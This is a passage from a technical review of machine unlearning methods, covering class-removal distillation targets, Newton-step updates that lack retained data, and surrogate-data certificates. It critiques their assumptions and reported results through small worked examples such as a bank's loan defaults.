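Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, use proportional rescaling. Their method, DELETE, keeps a frozen copy of the original network, masks the removed class in its outputs and trains the working copy to match the result. If q_c is the working copy's current probability for the removed class, the loss is

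−ln(1 − q_c) + KL(rescaled target ‖ current shares of the other classes).

The first term lowers the probability of the removed class, and the second keeps the other classes in their original proportions. The second term is zero when fine-tuning starts and grows only if fine-tuning changes those proportions.

Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni's *RKLU* instead adds an equal share of the removed class's probability to each remaining class. This preserves the order of the remaining classes' probabilities but not their ratios. If the old network gave the removed class almost all the probability for a picture, the result is nearly uniform over the remaining classes.

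An older family of methods gives every forgotten example a single wrong label. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a label is also a target distribution, with all the probability on one class.

| Target | Dog and car, if cat had 0.70 | Dog and car, if cat had 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Proportional with a 2:1 tilt towards dog | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
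| Equal shares (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Uniform | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Wrong label "dog" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The right-hand column matters more in practice, because fine-tuning uses the forget set, and the old network's predictions on its own training examples usually have very high confidence.

On CIFAR-10, DELETE reduced accuracy on the removed class to zero and kept 95.0% test accuracy on the others, compared with 95.2% for the retrained model. Using random wrong labels instead kept only 82.2%. On CIFAR-100 with 20 classes removed, DELETE kept 79.3%, compared with 80.4% after retraining.

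Zhou and colleagues also tested flatter targets by dividing the logits of the remaining classes by a temperature T. At T = 5, which would turn shares of 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.52 and 0.48, accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes fell to 76.9%. At T = 15 it was 18.8%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the removed class stayed at zero throughout, so flattening the target harmed performance on the remaining classes without removing anything more.

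RKLU's nearly uniform targets did much less harm. After Kumar and colleagues removed one TinyImageNet class from a ResNet-18, accuracy on the remaining data was 66.5%, almost the same as the retrained model's 66.3%. Both scores are below the original network's 70.2%. Deleting one class in 200 should hardly affect the others, so the retrained model may have had a worse training run, which would make it a poor baseline. On a collection of newsgroup posts, where retraining did not lower accuracy, RKLU scored 69.8% with the language model DistilBERT, compared with 71.0% after retraining, and 67.2% with the larger RoBERTa, compared with 71.4%. The two groups used different datasets and training settings, so their results don't show how close to uniform a target can be without doing much harm.

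Kumar and colleagues also applied their target to randomly chosen images, where the label-shift argument does not hold. A network retrained without these images would still classify most of them correctly, but RKLU sets the probability of the correct class to zero. Unlearning 500 random CIFAR-10 images this way lowered test accuracy from 95.3% to 82.5%, because the network learned to reject the correct labels of those images and this spread to images outside the forget set.

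### What stays inside the network

After BiasShift, a model can give the right probabilities, but the removed class's bias is far below the others, so anyone who can read the last layer can tell which class was removed.

Zheng and colleagues found that retraining leaves a similar mark if the network keeps an output for the missing class. During training, each example raises the bias of its own class and lowers the biases of all the others, in proportion to the probability the network gave them. A class with no examples never gets an increase, so its bias keeps falling. They propose two training methods that prevent very low biases. These make the removed class harder to identify, but they move the network away from the retrained model, whose bias for that class is low. Hiding the class and matching retraining therefore require different methods.

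The larger concern is the earlier layers, which turn an image into the features that the last layer uses. Wang and colleagues plotted these features for several unlearned networks. After SalUn, the removed class still formed a separate cluster, whereas in the retrained network it had merged with a similar class. Zhou and colleagues addressed this by freezing the last layer and letting DELETE change only the earlier ones. Accuracy still fell to zero on the removed class and was 95.4% on the others, so DELETE does not depend on changing a bias.

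Filters such as Output Space Redistribution do not change the earlier layers, so the network keeps features it learned from the removed classes. When Peng and colleagues removed 60 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, the filtered ResNet-18 correctly classified 91.8% of images from the remaining 40, compared with 88.6% for the retrained network. They count higher accuracy as better, but the extra three points probably come from the deleted images. Both networks chose among the same 40 classes, and the main difference between them is that the filtered one had learned its features from all 100.

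## Updating the parameters with only the model and the removed data

When a deletion removes individual records instead of a whole class, the old model's outputs do not provide enough information to correct the model. Another approach is to update the parameters by estimating how far the minimum of the loss moves when the removed examples no longer contribute to it. This gives a short formula in which only one quantity depends on the remaining training data, which are unavailable here.

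### The Newton update

Let L_r(w) and L_f(w) be the total loss on the retain set and on the forget set, each a sum over examples. Training minimises L_r + L_f and ends at the parameters w*. If training really has reached a minimum, the two gradients cancel there, as in the earlier subtraction of losses, so the model and the forget set supply the retained gradient for free:

∇L_r(w*) = −∇L_f(w*).

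The retrained parameters w_r are the point where the retained gradient is zero. Close to w*, that gradient changes roughly in a straight line:

∇L_r(w) ≈ −∇L_f(w*) + H_r · (w − w*),

where H_r is the Hessian of the retained loss at w*. Setting this to zero gives the *Newton update*:

w_r ≈ w* + H_r⁻¹ · ∇L_f(w*).

The Hessian supplies the pull that plain gradient ascent lacks, because it shortens the step in directions where the retained loss rises steeply.

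Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) built an early certified method on this update in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. For a linear model with squared loss, the update is exact because the loss is quadratic. For other convex losses, they show that after the update removes one of n examples, the size of the gradient on the retained data is at most 4KC²/(λ²(n − 1)). K measures how quickly the curvature changes, C is the largest gradient of any one example, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

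Guo and colleagues also warn that parameters close to the retrained ones can still reveal the removed data. In their example, only one training record affects a certain weight. Retraining without it, using a penalty, sets that weight to exactly zero, so any nonzero value left after removal reveals that the record was there. They therefore add a random term to the training loss, large enough to hide the remaining error.

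### Two small examples

Suppose a model's only parameter is the mean of 100 values, which is 10, and we have to remove ten values whose mean is 19. With a loss of ½(w − x)² per value, the forget gradient is 10 × (10 − 19) = −90. Each value's loss has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian for the 90 retained values is 90. The update gives 10 − 90/90 = 9, which is exactly the mean of the retained values, and needs no information about them except their count.

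Suppose the model is a line through the origin, y = wx, with a fitted slope of 2, and we have to remove the point (1, 5). The forget gradient is 1 × (2 − 5) = −3. The retained Hessian is the sum of the squared inputs that remain. If the squared inputs summed to 10 before the deletion, the retained Hessian is 9 and the new slope is 2 − 3/9 = 1.67. If they summed to 100, it is 99 and the new slope is 2 − 3/99 = 1.97. The model and the removed point are the same in both cases, so they can't determine the new slope on their own.

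The bank had the same problem. If its model fits one default rate to each place by squared error, the Hessian's entry for town is the number of remaining town loans, and the bank no longer had that number.

Radić and colleagues prove that the gap can be large for ridge regression, linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In their setting, each record belongs to one category and has a label of +1 or −1. A category with equal numbers of positive and negative records gets a coefficient of zero, however many records it holds. But with a penalty of 1, deleting one positive record moves the coefficient to −1/2 if the category held two records and to −1/6 if it held six. They construct datasets in which every fitted coefficient is zero, so the model contains no information about which of them produced it, whereas exact unlearning of single records would require at least 0.2 bits per training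 example.

### How little retained data would be enough

Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, estimate the Hessian from a small random sample of retained examples and scale it up to the size of the retain set. For squared loss and the usual classification loss, this requires only the sample's inputs, because the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels. In the slope example, a few retained x-values, without their y-values, would show whether the sum was nearer 9 or 99.

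For squared loss, they show that the result is, with high probability, within

c · γ · Δ · √(d/m)

of the retrained parameters, where c is a constant, γ is the forget fraction, d is the number of parameters and m is the size of the sample. Δ is the distance between the best parameters for the retained data and the best for the forgotten data. Training a new model on the sample alone would give an error of about √(d/m), so using the old model and the forget set multiplies the error by roughly γΔ. As long as γΔ is at most 1, no method with the same information can improve on the overall accuracy by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires many more sampled examples than parameters, which rules out large networks.

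### Estimating the Hessian from the forget set

Ahmed and colleagues try to estimate the retained Hessian with no retained examples at all. Their method starts from how the loss changes when the parameters move by a small vector v. To second order, the change in the retained loss is

change_r(v) ≈ −∇L_f(w*) · v + ½ vᵀ H_r v.

The first term uses the free gradient. If we knew change_r(v), each choice of v would give one linear equation for the entries of H_r. The method therefore has four steps:

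1. Draw several hundred random vectors v, with every entry from a standard normal distribution.
2. Compute the loss change for each.
3. Find the matrix X that comes closest to satisfying all the equations, measured by the average squared mismatch.
4. Allow only matrices that are positive semidefinite, meaning that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, since this is true of every convex loss. The search is then a *semidefinite programme*, a standard kind of convex optimisation.

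Without the retain set, nobody can compute change_r(v). Ahmed and colleagues replace it with change_f(v), the change in the loss on the forget set. They argue that both changes tend to zero as v shrinks, so the two must be close.

They also give an error bound. If the two loss changes never differ by more than κ, then

‖Ĥ_r − H_r‖ ≤ 2κ√d / (d + 2),

where Ĥ_r is the estimate and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They conclude that the estimate improves as the number of parameters grows.

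### What the substitution does

The slope example shows the problem with the argument about small changes. When the retained Hessian is 9, moving the slope by v = 0.1 raises the retained loss by 0.345 and lowers the loss on the removed point by 0.295. Both changes are small, but they have opposite signs because the two gradients are opposite. The curvature term that the method is meant to measure is only 0.045. Making v smaller does not help, because the curvature term shrinks with the square of v, while the difference between the losses shrinks only in proportion to v.

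With the substitution, v = 0.1 gives an estimated curvature of −119 and v = −0.1 gives 121. The best fit to both is their average, 1, which is the curvature of the removed point.

The same happens in general. To second order, the forget loss changes by ∇L_f(w*) · v + ½ vᵀ H_f v, where H_f is the forget set's Hessian. Putting this into the equation that the method tries to satisfy leaves a mismatch of

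½ vᵀ (X − H_f) v − 2 ∇L_f(w*) · v.

Write M = X − H_f, and let tr stand for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because v and −v are equally likely, the cross term cancels, and the average squared mismatch is

½ tr(M²) + ¼ (tr M)² + 4‖∇L_f(w*)‖².

Only the first two terms depend on X, and they are smallest when M = 0. Given enough perturbations, the method therefore returns H_f, which anyone with the forget set could compute directly. For squared loss, which Ahmed and colleagues use in their main experiments, the expansion is exact for perturbations of any size.

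H_f is also on the wrong scale. The loss in the paper and its supplement is a sum over examples, so a random tenth of the data has about a ninth of the curvature of the retained data, and the update is about nine times too long. In the example of the mean, the update gives 10 − 90/10 = 1 instead of 9. Multiplying H_f by the ratio of retained to removed examples corrects this, but requires knowing the size of the training set.

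Even the rescaled version is right only if the forgotten and retained data have the same average curvature. The bank's deletions show when this holds.

| Deletion | Place | Retrained model | Using H_f | Using H_f, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 misrecorded loans | Town | 11.1% | −60% | 11.1% |
| 100 misrecorded loans | Country | 22.2% | −40% | 22.2% |
| Half of defaults | Town | 11.1% | −60% | 9.1% |
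| Half of defaults | Country | 17.6% | −40% | 20.5% |

The misrecorded loans were 60% town and 40% country, the same mix as the whole file, so the rescaled estimate is exact. The deleted defaults were half town and half country, so the estimate is wrong for both. With squared loss, the curvature depends only on the inputs, so the removal must leave the distribution of inputs unchanged for the method to work. With other losses, the curvature can also depend on the model's predictions or the labels. Random removals approximately satisfy the condition, but structured ones usually don't.

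This analysis also contradicts the error bound. Suppose there are 512 parameters, the forget gradient is zero, and H_r is greater than H_f by 1 in half of the directions and smaller by 1 in the rest. The estimate is H_f, so its error is √512, or about 22.6. With enough normal perturbations to determine the matrix, κ would be around 75 and the bound would be only about 6.6. The proof bounds the method's objective above and below by two other functions and relies on the objective's minimizer lying between theirs, but the bounds don't guarantee this.

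A second theorem bounds the gradient left on the retained data but omits the error in the Hessian. For squared loss, its bound is zero whichever Hessian the update uses. But in the slope example, using H_f gives a slope of −1, where the retained gradient is not zero.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ahmed and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to extract features from CIFAR-10 images, then trained a linear classifier on those features. They then removed randomly chosen images. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the updated classifier was than the retrained one. It also shows the success rate of a membership inference attack, where random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

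| Images removed | Perturbations | Gap, test images | Gap, retained images | Gap, removed images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.4% |
| 10% | 250 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 56.2% |
| 10% | 500 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 51.4% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 49.0% |
| 15% | 500 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 55.8% |

The gaps are small for the smallest removal and with the most perturbations, but a random removal barely changes a linear classifier anyway. After a 10% removal, the retrained classifier was right on 74% of retained images and 72% of both removed and test images. The original classifier was trained on both the retained and the removed images, so it should have scored about 74% on each of those sets and 72% on the test images. Without any update, the gaps would therefore probably have been about 0 points on the retained and test images and 2 points on the removed images, smaller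 than those of the update with 500 perturbations. These results show that the update can avoid damaging the classifier, but they are a weak test of whether it removes the influence of the removed images.

Larger removals did worse, but the algebra implies that with an ideal fit they should do better, because a larger random forget set is more representative and its Hessian is closer in scale to the retained one. The number of perturbations is a more likely cause of the worse results. ResNet-18 normally produces 512 features, so the Hessian has 131,328 distinct entries, and 500 or even 1,000 equations can't determine that many unknowns. Many different matrices fit the equations, so the result depends on which one the solver returns.

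Raising λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights, from 0 to 0.001 also reduced the gaps, to 0, 1 and 0 points at 10% removal with 500 perturbations. Ahmed and colleagues see this as support for their second theorem, but a penalty also adds curvature, which shortens the step and keeps the classifier closer to the original.

They compared their method with four others that do not use retained data, again removing 10% of CIFAR-10. NegGrad, which is gradient ascent on the forget set, had a test accuracy of 51.9%. JiT, which trains the model to give stable outputs on perturbed copies of the forgotten images, had 52.1%, and a method based on adversarial examples had 51.5%. Training on random wrong labels resulted in 20.6%. Their method had 70%, compared with 72% for retraining.

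All four alternatives lowered accuracy on removed and test images by nearly the same amount. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the forget set is random, the removed images resemble the test images, so a method that makes the model fail on one group makes it fail on the other. The paper also shows for logistic regression that combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can leave the model further from the retrained model than it was originally. Ahmed and colleagues' method does best in this comparison mainly because its changes do less harm to the classifier.

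The supplement reports results on three more datasets and compares the update with one that uses the exact retained Hessian, rather than with retraining. The two updates are usually within two points of each other, but both can be far from the retrained classifier.

| Dataset, 10% removed | Retrained (test / removed) | Exact Hessian | Estimated Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% / 72% | 70.3% / 70.2% | 70% / 68% |
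| CIFAR-100 | 56.0% / 56.2% | 49.8% / 48.7% | 51.6% / 49.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 59.3% / 60.2% | 54.6% / 53.5% | 55.0% / 54.5% |
| Caltech-256 | 54.4% / 54.8% | 47.6% / 45.0% | 49.4% / 48.4% |

With squared loss, updating with the exact Hessian should give the same model as retraining, but on Caltech-256 it scores almost 10 points lower than retraining on the removed images. Training may have stopped before the gradient reached zero, or the random noise in the update formula may have been too large. Either way, agreement with the exact-Hessian update is weak evidence that the estimated Hessian is right.

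### Mixed-linear networks

The loss of an ordinary deep network isn't convex, so H_r may have no inverse and a step based on it may lead uphill. Golatkar (2021), in *Mixed Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, avoids this by dividing a network's weights into two groups. The *core weights* come from data that nobody will ask to delete, and they stay fixed. The *user weights*, w, learn from the data that people may want to withdraw, and enter the output only linearly:

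output(x) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · w,

where f is the core network and ∇f(x) its gradient with respect to its weights. With squared loss, the training problem for w is quadratic, so the Newton update is exact again. Erasing the user weights altogether removes all the user data at once.

Ahmed and colleagues made the last few layers of a ResNet-18 linear in this way and removed 15% of the images from each of the same four datasets. Test accuracy was 1.7 to 3.5 points below the retrained network's. When they removed 20% of CIFAR-100, the gap was 2.2 points. Accuracy therefore did not collapse in these networks as it did in the linear classifier at 15%.

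The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence of unlearning than any of the linear experiments. The retrained network correctly classified 93.6% of the retained images and 87.7% of the removed ones, and the updated network correctly classified 93.5% and 86.7%. The original network had trained on both groups and should have done about equally well on them, so the update seems to have lowered accuracy on the removed images by several points relative to the retained ones.

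An update based on the unscaled H_f would be nearly six times too long here and should have pushed accuracy on the removed images much lower. Perhaps the code scales the quantities differently from the paper. If it averages the loss changes over the forget set but divides the gradient by the size of the whole training set, the error would almost cancel. The forget set was also a random sample, so its average curvature was close to that of the retained data. The experiment does not show how the method would handle a structured removal.

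Basaran and colleagues, from the same group, later took the Hessian from surrogate data instead.

### When the free gradient is no help

The zero-gradient argument fails if training stopped early, as it usually does for large networks. If the total gradient at the end of training was g, the retained gradient is g − ∇L_f(w*). The developer cannot recover g from the model alone, but can save it while the data still exist, as Shen and colleagues do.

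When a model fits its training data perfectly, every example's gradient is zero, including those in the forget set, so the Newton update changes nothing. Suppose two training records each determine one weight of a linear model, and the model fits both exactly with weights of 1 and 2. After the second record is deleted, the loss no longer depends on the second weight, and the old weights already minimise it. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) therefore defines the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data. If simplicity means small weights, the second weight in this example should be zero. The paper's method needs the gradients of the model's outputs on the retained examples, so it is not source-free.

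### Saving the curvature during training

A developer who expects deletions can save the full Hessian before discarding the data. The Hessian of a sum is the sum of the Hessians, so when a deletion request arrives, the developer can subtract the removed examples' part, H_f, to get H_r. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Sekhari and colleagues that works this way. In the slope example, the developer would store one number, the sum of squared inputs. The bank would store the number of loans in each place.

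A variant by Suriyakumar and colleagues stores the inverse of the full Hessian and uses it unchanged. This saves computation at deletion time but makes the step slightly too short. For the mean of 100 values, it gives 10 − 90/100 = 9.1 instead of 9.

With squared loss, the stored Hessian stays correct if the developer subtracts the removed data's contribution after each deletion. With other losses, the Hessian changes as the parameters move, so the stored copy gradually becomes outdated. Storage is the larger obstacle. The Hessian has about 262,000 entries for a model with 512 parameters, but would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 8 billion.

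Qiao and colleagues' own method stores one vector for each training example, which estimates how skipping that example would have changed the final parameters. At a step that uses the example, skipping it changes the parameters by the step size divided by the batch size, times the example's gradient. Each later step multiplies this change by approximately I − ηH_t, where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and H_t is the Hessian on that step's batch. The method can compute these products without forming the Hessian, so it can follow each change to the end of training and add up the changes from every epoch. To delete the example, the method adds the example's vector to the parameters, plus noise for the certificate. It does not require training to have reached a minimum.

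In 2024 experiments on handwritten digits, 20% of the training images were deleted one at a time. For a small convolutional network with 21,840 parameters, updating the parameters by addition took 0.027 seconds in total and gave a test accuracy of 91.5%, 2.25 points below retraining. The stored-Hessian update took 5,810 seconds, longer than retraining, and its accuracy was 10.25 points below retraining. But the noise for this network corresponded to ε = 100 and δ = 0.1, so the certificate guarantees practically nothing, because e¹⁰⁰ is more than 10⁴³.

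The vectors occupied 0.08 gigabytes, compared with 1.78 for the Hessian. At four bytes per number, these sizes imply a training set of about 1,000 images. For all 60,000 training images in MNIST, the vectors would take about 5 gigabytes, more than the Hessian. The method therefore saves storage only when the model has more parameters than the training set has examples, and even then it stores a vector as large as the model for every example.

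Each vector also records how one person's data changed the model, so a company that discarded its training data for privacy reasons would still store something derived from every record. Qiao and colleagues suggest giving the vectors to the people concerned, who would send them back with a deletion request.

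## Replacing the missing data with similar data

Basaran and colleagues estimate the retained curvature needed for the Newton update from a surrogate dataset instead of the forget set. They then add random noise to the parameters, adding more when the surrogate is less similar to the original data.

The method has four steps:

1. Compute the average Hessian of the loss over the surrogate data, H_s, at the trained parameters w*.
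2. Multiply it by n, the size of the training set, and subtract m · H_f, where H_f is the average Hessian of the m removed examples. The result estimates the total curvature of the retained data.
3. Take the Newton step, ŵ = w* + m · (n · H_s − m · H_f)⁻¹ · g, where g is the average gradient on the forget set.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.

The subtraction in the second step lets the method handle structured removals. The surrogate stands in for the full training set, including the kinds of example being removed, and the forget set determines which part of the curvature to subtract.

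Suppose the bank has to remove half of its defaulted loans, 60 in town and 60 in the country, but has lost the rest of its file. A neighbouring bank gives it records of 1,000 loans, 550 in town and 450 in the country, where the original file had 600 and 400. With squared error, the curvature for each place is the number of loans there, so the neighbour's default rates make no difference. The method therefore assumes that 490 town loans and 390 country loans remain, when the true numbers are 540 and 340. It estimates the new default rates as 10.2% in town and 19.2% in the country, but the correct rates are 11.1% and 17.6%.

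If the surrogate has too few examples of the kind being forgotten, the update can be badly wrong. If only 50 of the neighbour's 1,000 loans were in the country, the update would estimate that 50 − 60 = −10 country loans remain and set the country's default rate to 450%.

### How much noise the certificate needs

To certify the result, Basaran and colleagues bound the distance between ŵ and the retrained parameters. Let n₁ be the size of the original training set, n₂ the size of the surrogate, and TV the total variation distance between the distributions behind them. The distance is at most

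Δ = 2 · h · L · m² / (α³ · n₁²) + ‖g‖ · m · [(n₁ − n₂) · β + 2 · n₂ · β · TV] / [(n₁α − mβ) · (n₂α − mβ)].

The other constants describe the loss, whose curvature is between α and β in every direction. L is the largest possible gradient of one example's loss, and h (which Basaran and colleagues write as γ) limits how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move.

The first term is the error the Newton step would have even with the original data. The second term comes from using the wrong curvature. The two average Hessians can differ by at most 2β · TV, and inverting them magnifies the difference most when α is small. The bound holds only if n₁ and n₂ are both above mβ/α, so the forget fraction must stay below α/β.

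The n₁ − n₂ term in the bound is avoidable. It arises because the proof multiplies the surrogate's average Hessian by the surrogate's own size. If the bank did this with 10,000 borrowed loans in the same proportions, it would assume that 5,440 town loans remained, and the town rate would fall only from 20% to 19.1%. Multiplying by n₁ instead corrects the scale and removes the term, and anyone who can compute the bound already knows n₁.

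The noise then follows a standard formula from differential privacy:

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)).

Take n₁ = n₂ = 10,000, m = 100, α = 0.1, β = h = L = 1, a gradient norm of 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Total variation distance | Newton error | Surrogate error | Δ | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect surrogate) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.249 | 1.2 |
| 1 (no overlap) | 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.447 | 2.2 |

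Most of the noise at a distance of 0.2 would remain even with a perfect surrogate. This noise is also far too large for a usable model. With these constants, the trained parameter vector is at most L/α = 10 units long. A linear classifier with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 parameters, and noise of 1.2 in each gives a noise vector about 86 units long. A larger training set greatly reduces the noise because each removal moves the minimum less. With 100,000 examples in both datasets and still 100 removals, the noise at a distance of 0.2 falls to about 0.03 per parameter, or about 2 units in total.

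### Measuring the distance to data that no longer exist

The bound needs the total variation distance between the surrogate and the original data, and nobody can measure that directly once the original data are gone. Basaran and colleagues replace it with a limit based on the KL divergence. Writing p_s for the surrogate distribution and p for the original one,

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(p_s ‖ p))).

The divergence splits into a part about labels and a part about inputs:

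KL(p_s ‖ p) = average of ln[p_s(y | x)/p(y | x)] over surrogate examples + KL(p_s(x) ‖ p(x)).

For the label part, they train a second classifier on the surrogate data. For each surrogate example, they divide the probability this classifier assigns to the correct label by the probability the original classifier assigns to it, and take the logarithm. They then average these logarithms.

The input part needs samples from p(x), and they get these from the original classifier with an idea from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. Write f_y(x) for the classifier's logit for class y. If we read exp(f_y(x)) as an unscaled probability of the pair (x, y), then adding it up over the classes gives an unscaled density for the input alone:

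p(x) ∝ Σ_y exp(f_y(x)).

Langevin sampling can draw from such a density even when the scaling constant is unknown. It starts at a random input and repeatedly moves a little towards higher density, adding random noise at each step. Basaran and colleagues generate 1,000 inputs this way, taking 4,000 steps for each.

Finally, they train a small network T to tell the surrogate inputs from the generated ones by maximising

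[average of T(x) over surrogate inputs] − ln[average of exp(T(x)) over generated inputs].

With unlimited data, the maximum of this expression, known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, equals the KL divergence between the two input distributions.

### Why the classifier cannot supply the density

Adding the same amount c(x) to every logit for an input x doesn't change the classifier's probabilities, because the softmax cancels it, but it multiplies the density in the formula above by e^(c(x)).

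The bank's classifier gives default probabilities of 20% in town and 30% in the country. It could produce them with logits of ln 0.2 and ln 0.8 for a town borrower, and ln 0.3 and ln 0.7 for a country borrower. The exponentials of the logits add up to 1 in both places, so the implied mix of borrowers is half town and half country. Adding ln 1.5 to both town logits gives the correct mix, 60% town and 40% country. Adding ln 9 to both country logits instead gives 10% town and 90% country. All three classifiers make identical predictions and have the same training loss, so training on the bank's loan records cannot single out the one with the correct mix, p(x).

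Grathwohl and colleagues note this freedom and use it to train the density along with the classifier, by adding ln p(x) to the usual objective, ln p(y | x). On CIFAR-10, the resulting network could generate recognisable images and classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. An ordinary classifier's density is not trained in this way, so it depends on incidental factors such as the starting parameters and the penalty on large weights.

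Basaran and colleagues use linear classifiers in most of their experiments, which creates a further problem. A linear classifier's logits grow without limit in some directions, so the implied density does too, and its total over all possible inputs is infinite. There is no distribution to sample from unless the sampler keeps the inputs within some range.

For many models, the method also spends effort on the label part of the divergence, which the bound does not need. When the curvature depends only on the inputs, as it does for linear models with the usual losses, the distance between the input distributions is enough. But the original classifier does not determine that distance, whereas two classifiers can estimate the label part reasonably well.

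The last step also has a weakness, because a certificate requires an upper limit on the divergence, but the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives a lower limit for any fixed network T. A poorly trained T makes the two datasets look more alike than they are, and the method then adds too little noise. An overfitted T can make them look less alike than they are. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no reliable lower limit computed from N samples can exceed a value of order ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states this ceiling as ln N itself. The ceiling matters less here than the direction of the error, because with 1,000 samples it is about 6.9, and a divergence of 6.9 already gives a distance limit of 0.9995.

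### What is left of the certificate

Basaran and colleagues partly concede this. Their theorem assumes the exact distance is known, and they say the practical version offers "potentially weaker but still meaningful privacy guarantees".

Their appendix compares the estimated Δ with one computed with knowledge of the original data. For synthetic data, the exact divergence has a closed form. The original inputs had 50 independent coordinates, and in the surrogate every pair of coordinates had a correlation of ζ.

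| ζ | Exact Δ | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.35 ± 0.23 |
| 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.38 ± 0.13 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 ± 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |

The averages agree well, which is surprising given the problems with the density, but a company unlearning data would rely on a single run. At ζ = 0.02, a run at the lower end of the margin would give a Δ of 0.09, and so less than half the necessary noise. The agreement at the bottom of the table is also a weak test. The divergence there is about 1.7, which puts the distance limit at 0.90, so an infinite estimate of the divergence could raise the limit by only 11%.

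No exact value was available for Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog photographs sorted by breed, so the reference was another Donsker–Varadhan estimate, computed from the original and surrogate data together. Across the two datasets, the average estimate fell below the reference in three of eight settings.

A simple way to avoid estimating the distance is to assume the worst case and set it to 1. The certificate then holds for any surrogate that meets the other conditions. In the worked example, this would raise the noise from 1.2 to 2.2. The increase is larger when the Newton error is a smaller part of the total, up to a factor of five for a true distance of 0.2.

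The constants are a more serious problem. Basaran and colleagues tune α, β, L and h for their experiments instead of deriving them, and acknowledge that this "may lead to approximate certifications". The appendix gives α = 1.01 and β = 1, which is impossible because α is the smallest curvature and β the largest. The penalty on large weights guarantees an α of only about 0.01. With that value and β = 1, the theorem would cover removals of up to 1% of the data, but most experiments remove 10%. The Newton error also depends on 1/α³, so replacing 0.01 with 1.01 makes it about a million times smaller.

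The theorem may be sound, but the experiments do not provide a meaningful certificate of unlearning at the privacy settings used. The appendix lists ε as 5e³, presumably 5,000, and δ as 1. Because no probability exceeds 1, any two models satisfy the definition of certified unlearning at δ = 1. Even if that value is a misprint, an ε of 5,000 permits almost any difference between the models. These settings also make the noise about 36,000 times smaller than it would be at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

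### What the experiments show about the update

The results are better evidence for the first three steps of the method, which take the curvature from the surrogate data. Basaran and colleagues split each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, Stanford Dogs and Caltech-256 (photographs of everyday objects), into an original part and a surrogate part. They divided the classes between the two parts in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A lower concentration parameter ξ makes the split more skewed and the two parts less alike. They trained linear classifiers on features from a ResNet-18 and removed 10% of the original part.

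The Stanford Dogs results include the classifier before unlearning, which makes them the most informative.

| ξ | Removed images: before | Removed: retrained | Removed: surrogate update | Test: retrained | Test: surrogate update | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 84.6% | 75.6% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 72.2% | 0.51 |
| 36 | 83.1% | 71.5% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 83.6% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 0.31 |

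Accuracy on the removed images fell by about 11 points, nearly the same as with retraining, while test accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the retrained classifier's. Leaving the classifier unchanged would not have produced this drop. Using the original data's Hessian instead of the surrogate's changed the accuracies by about a point or less. Results were similar when 1% or 20% of the data were removed at ξ = 100.

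The accuracies hardly depend on how far the surrogate is from the original data, although the required noise is 1.6 times as high at ξ = 13 as at ξ = 100. Likewise, on the synthetic data, test accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.7% at every ζ while the exact Δ nearly doubled. Accuracy probably stayed stable because the ε and δ that Basaran and colleagues chose made the noise negligible in every run, at less than 0.0001 per parameter on Stanford Dogs. They instead take the stability as a sign that properly scaled noise preserves performance.

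The surrogates were also quite similar to the originals. If the Dirichlet distribution split each class in two, even at ξ = 13 each part typically received between 40% and 60% of a class. A test with two separate datasets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, is closer to what a company would face. Basaran and colleagues trained on each and used the other as the surrogate. Test accuracy in both cases was within a percentage point of the accuracy with the original Hessian.

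They also report a membership inference attack, which succeeded about half the time after unlearning, as it should. But on the synthetic data it scored 47.6% against the original classifier, before any unlearning, and 47.4% against the retrained one. The attack could not detect the removed examples there even in a model trained on them, so it cannot show whether unlearning worked. They also measured relearning time, the number of training steps needed to recover performance on the removed data. On Stanford Dogs at ξ = 13, the retrained classifier needed 70 steps and the updated one only 15, which suggests that some traces of the data remained. At the other two settings, the relearning times were close.

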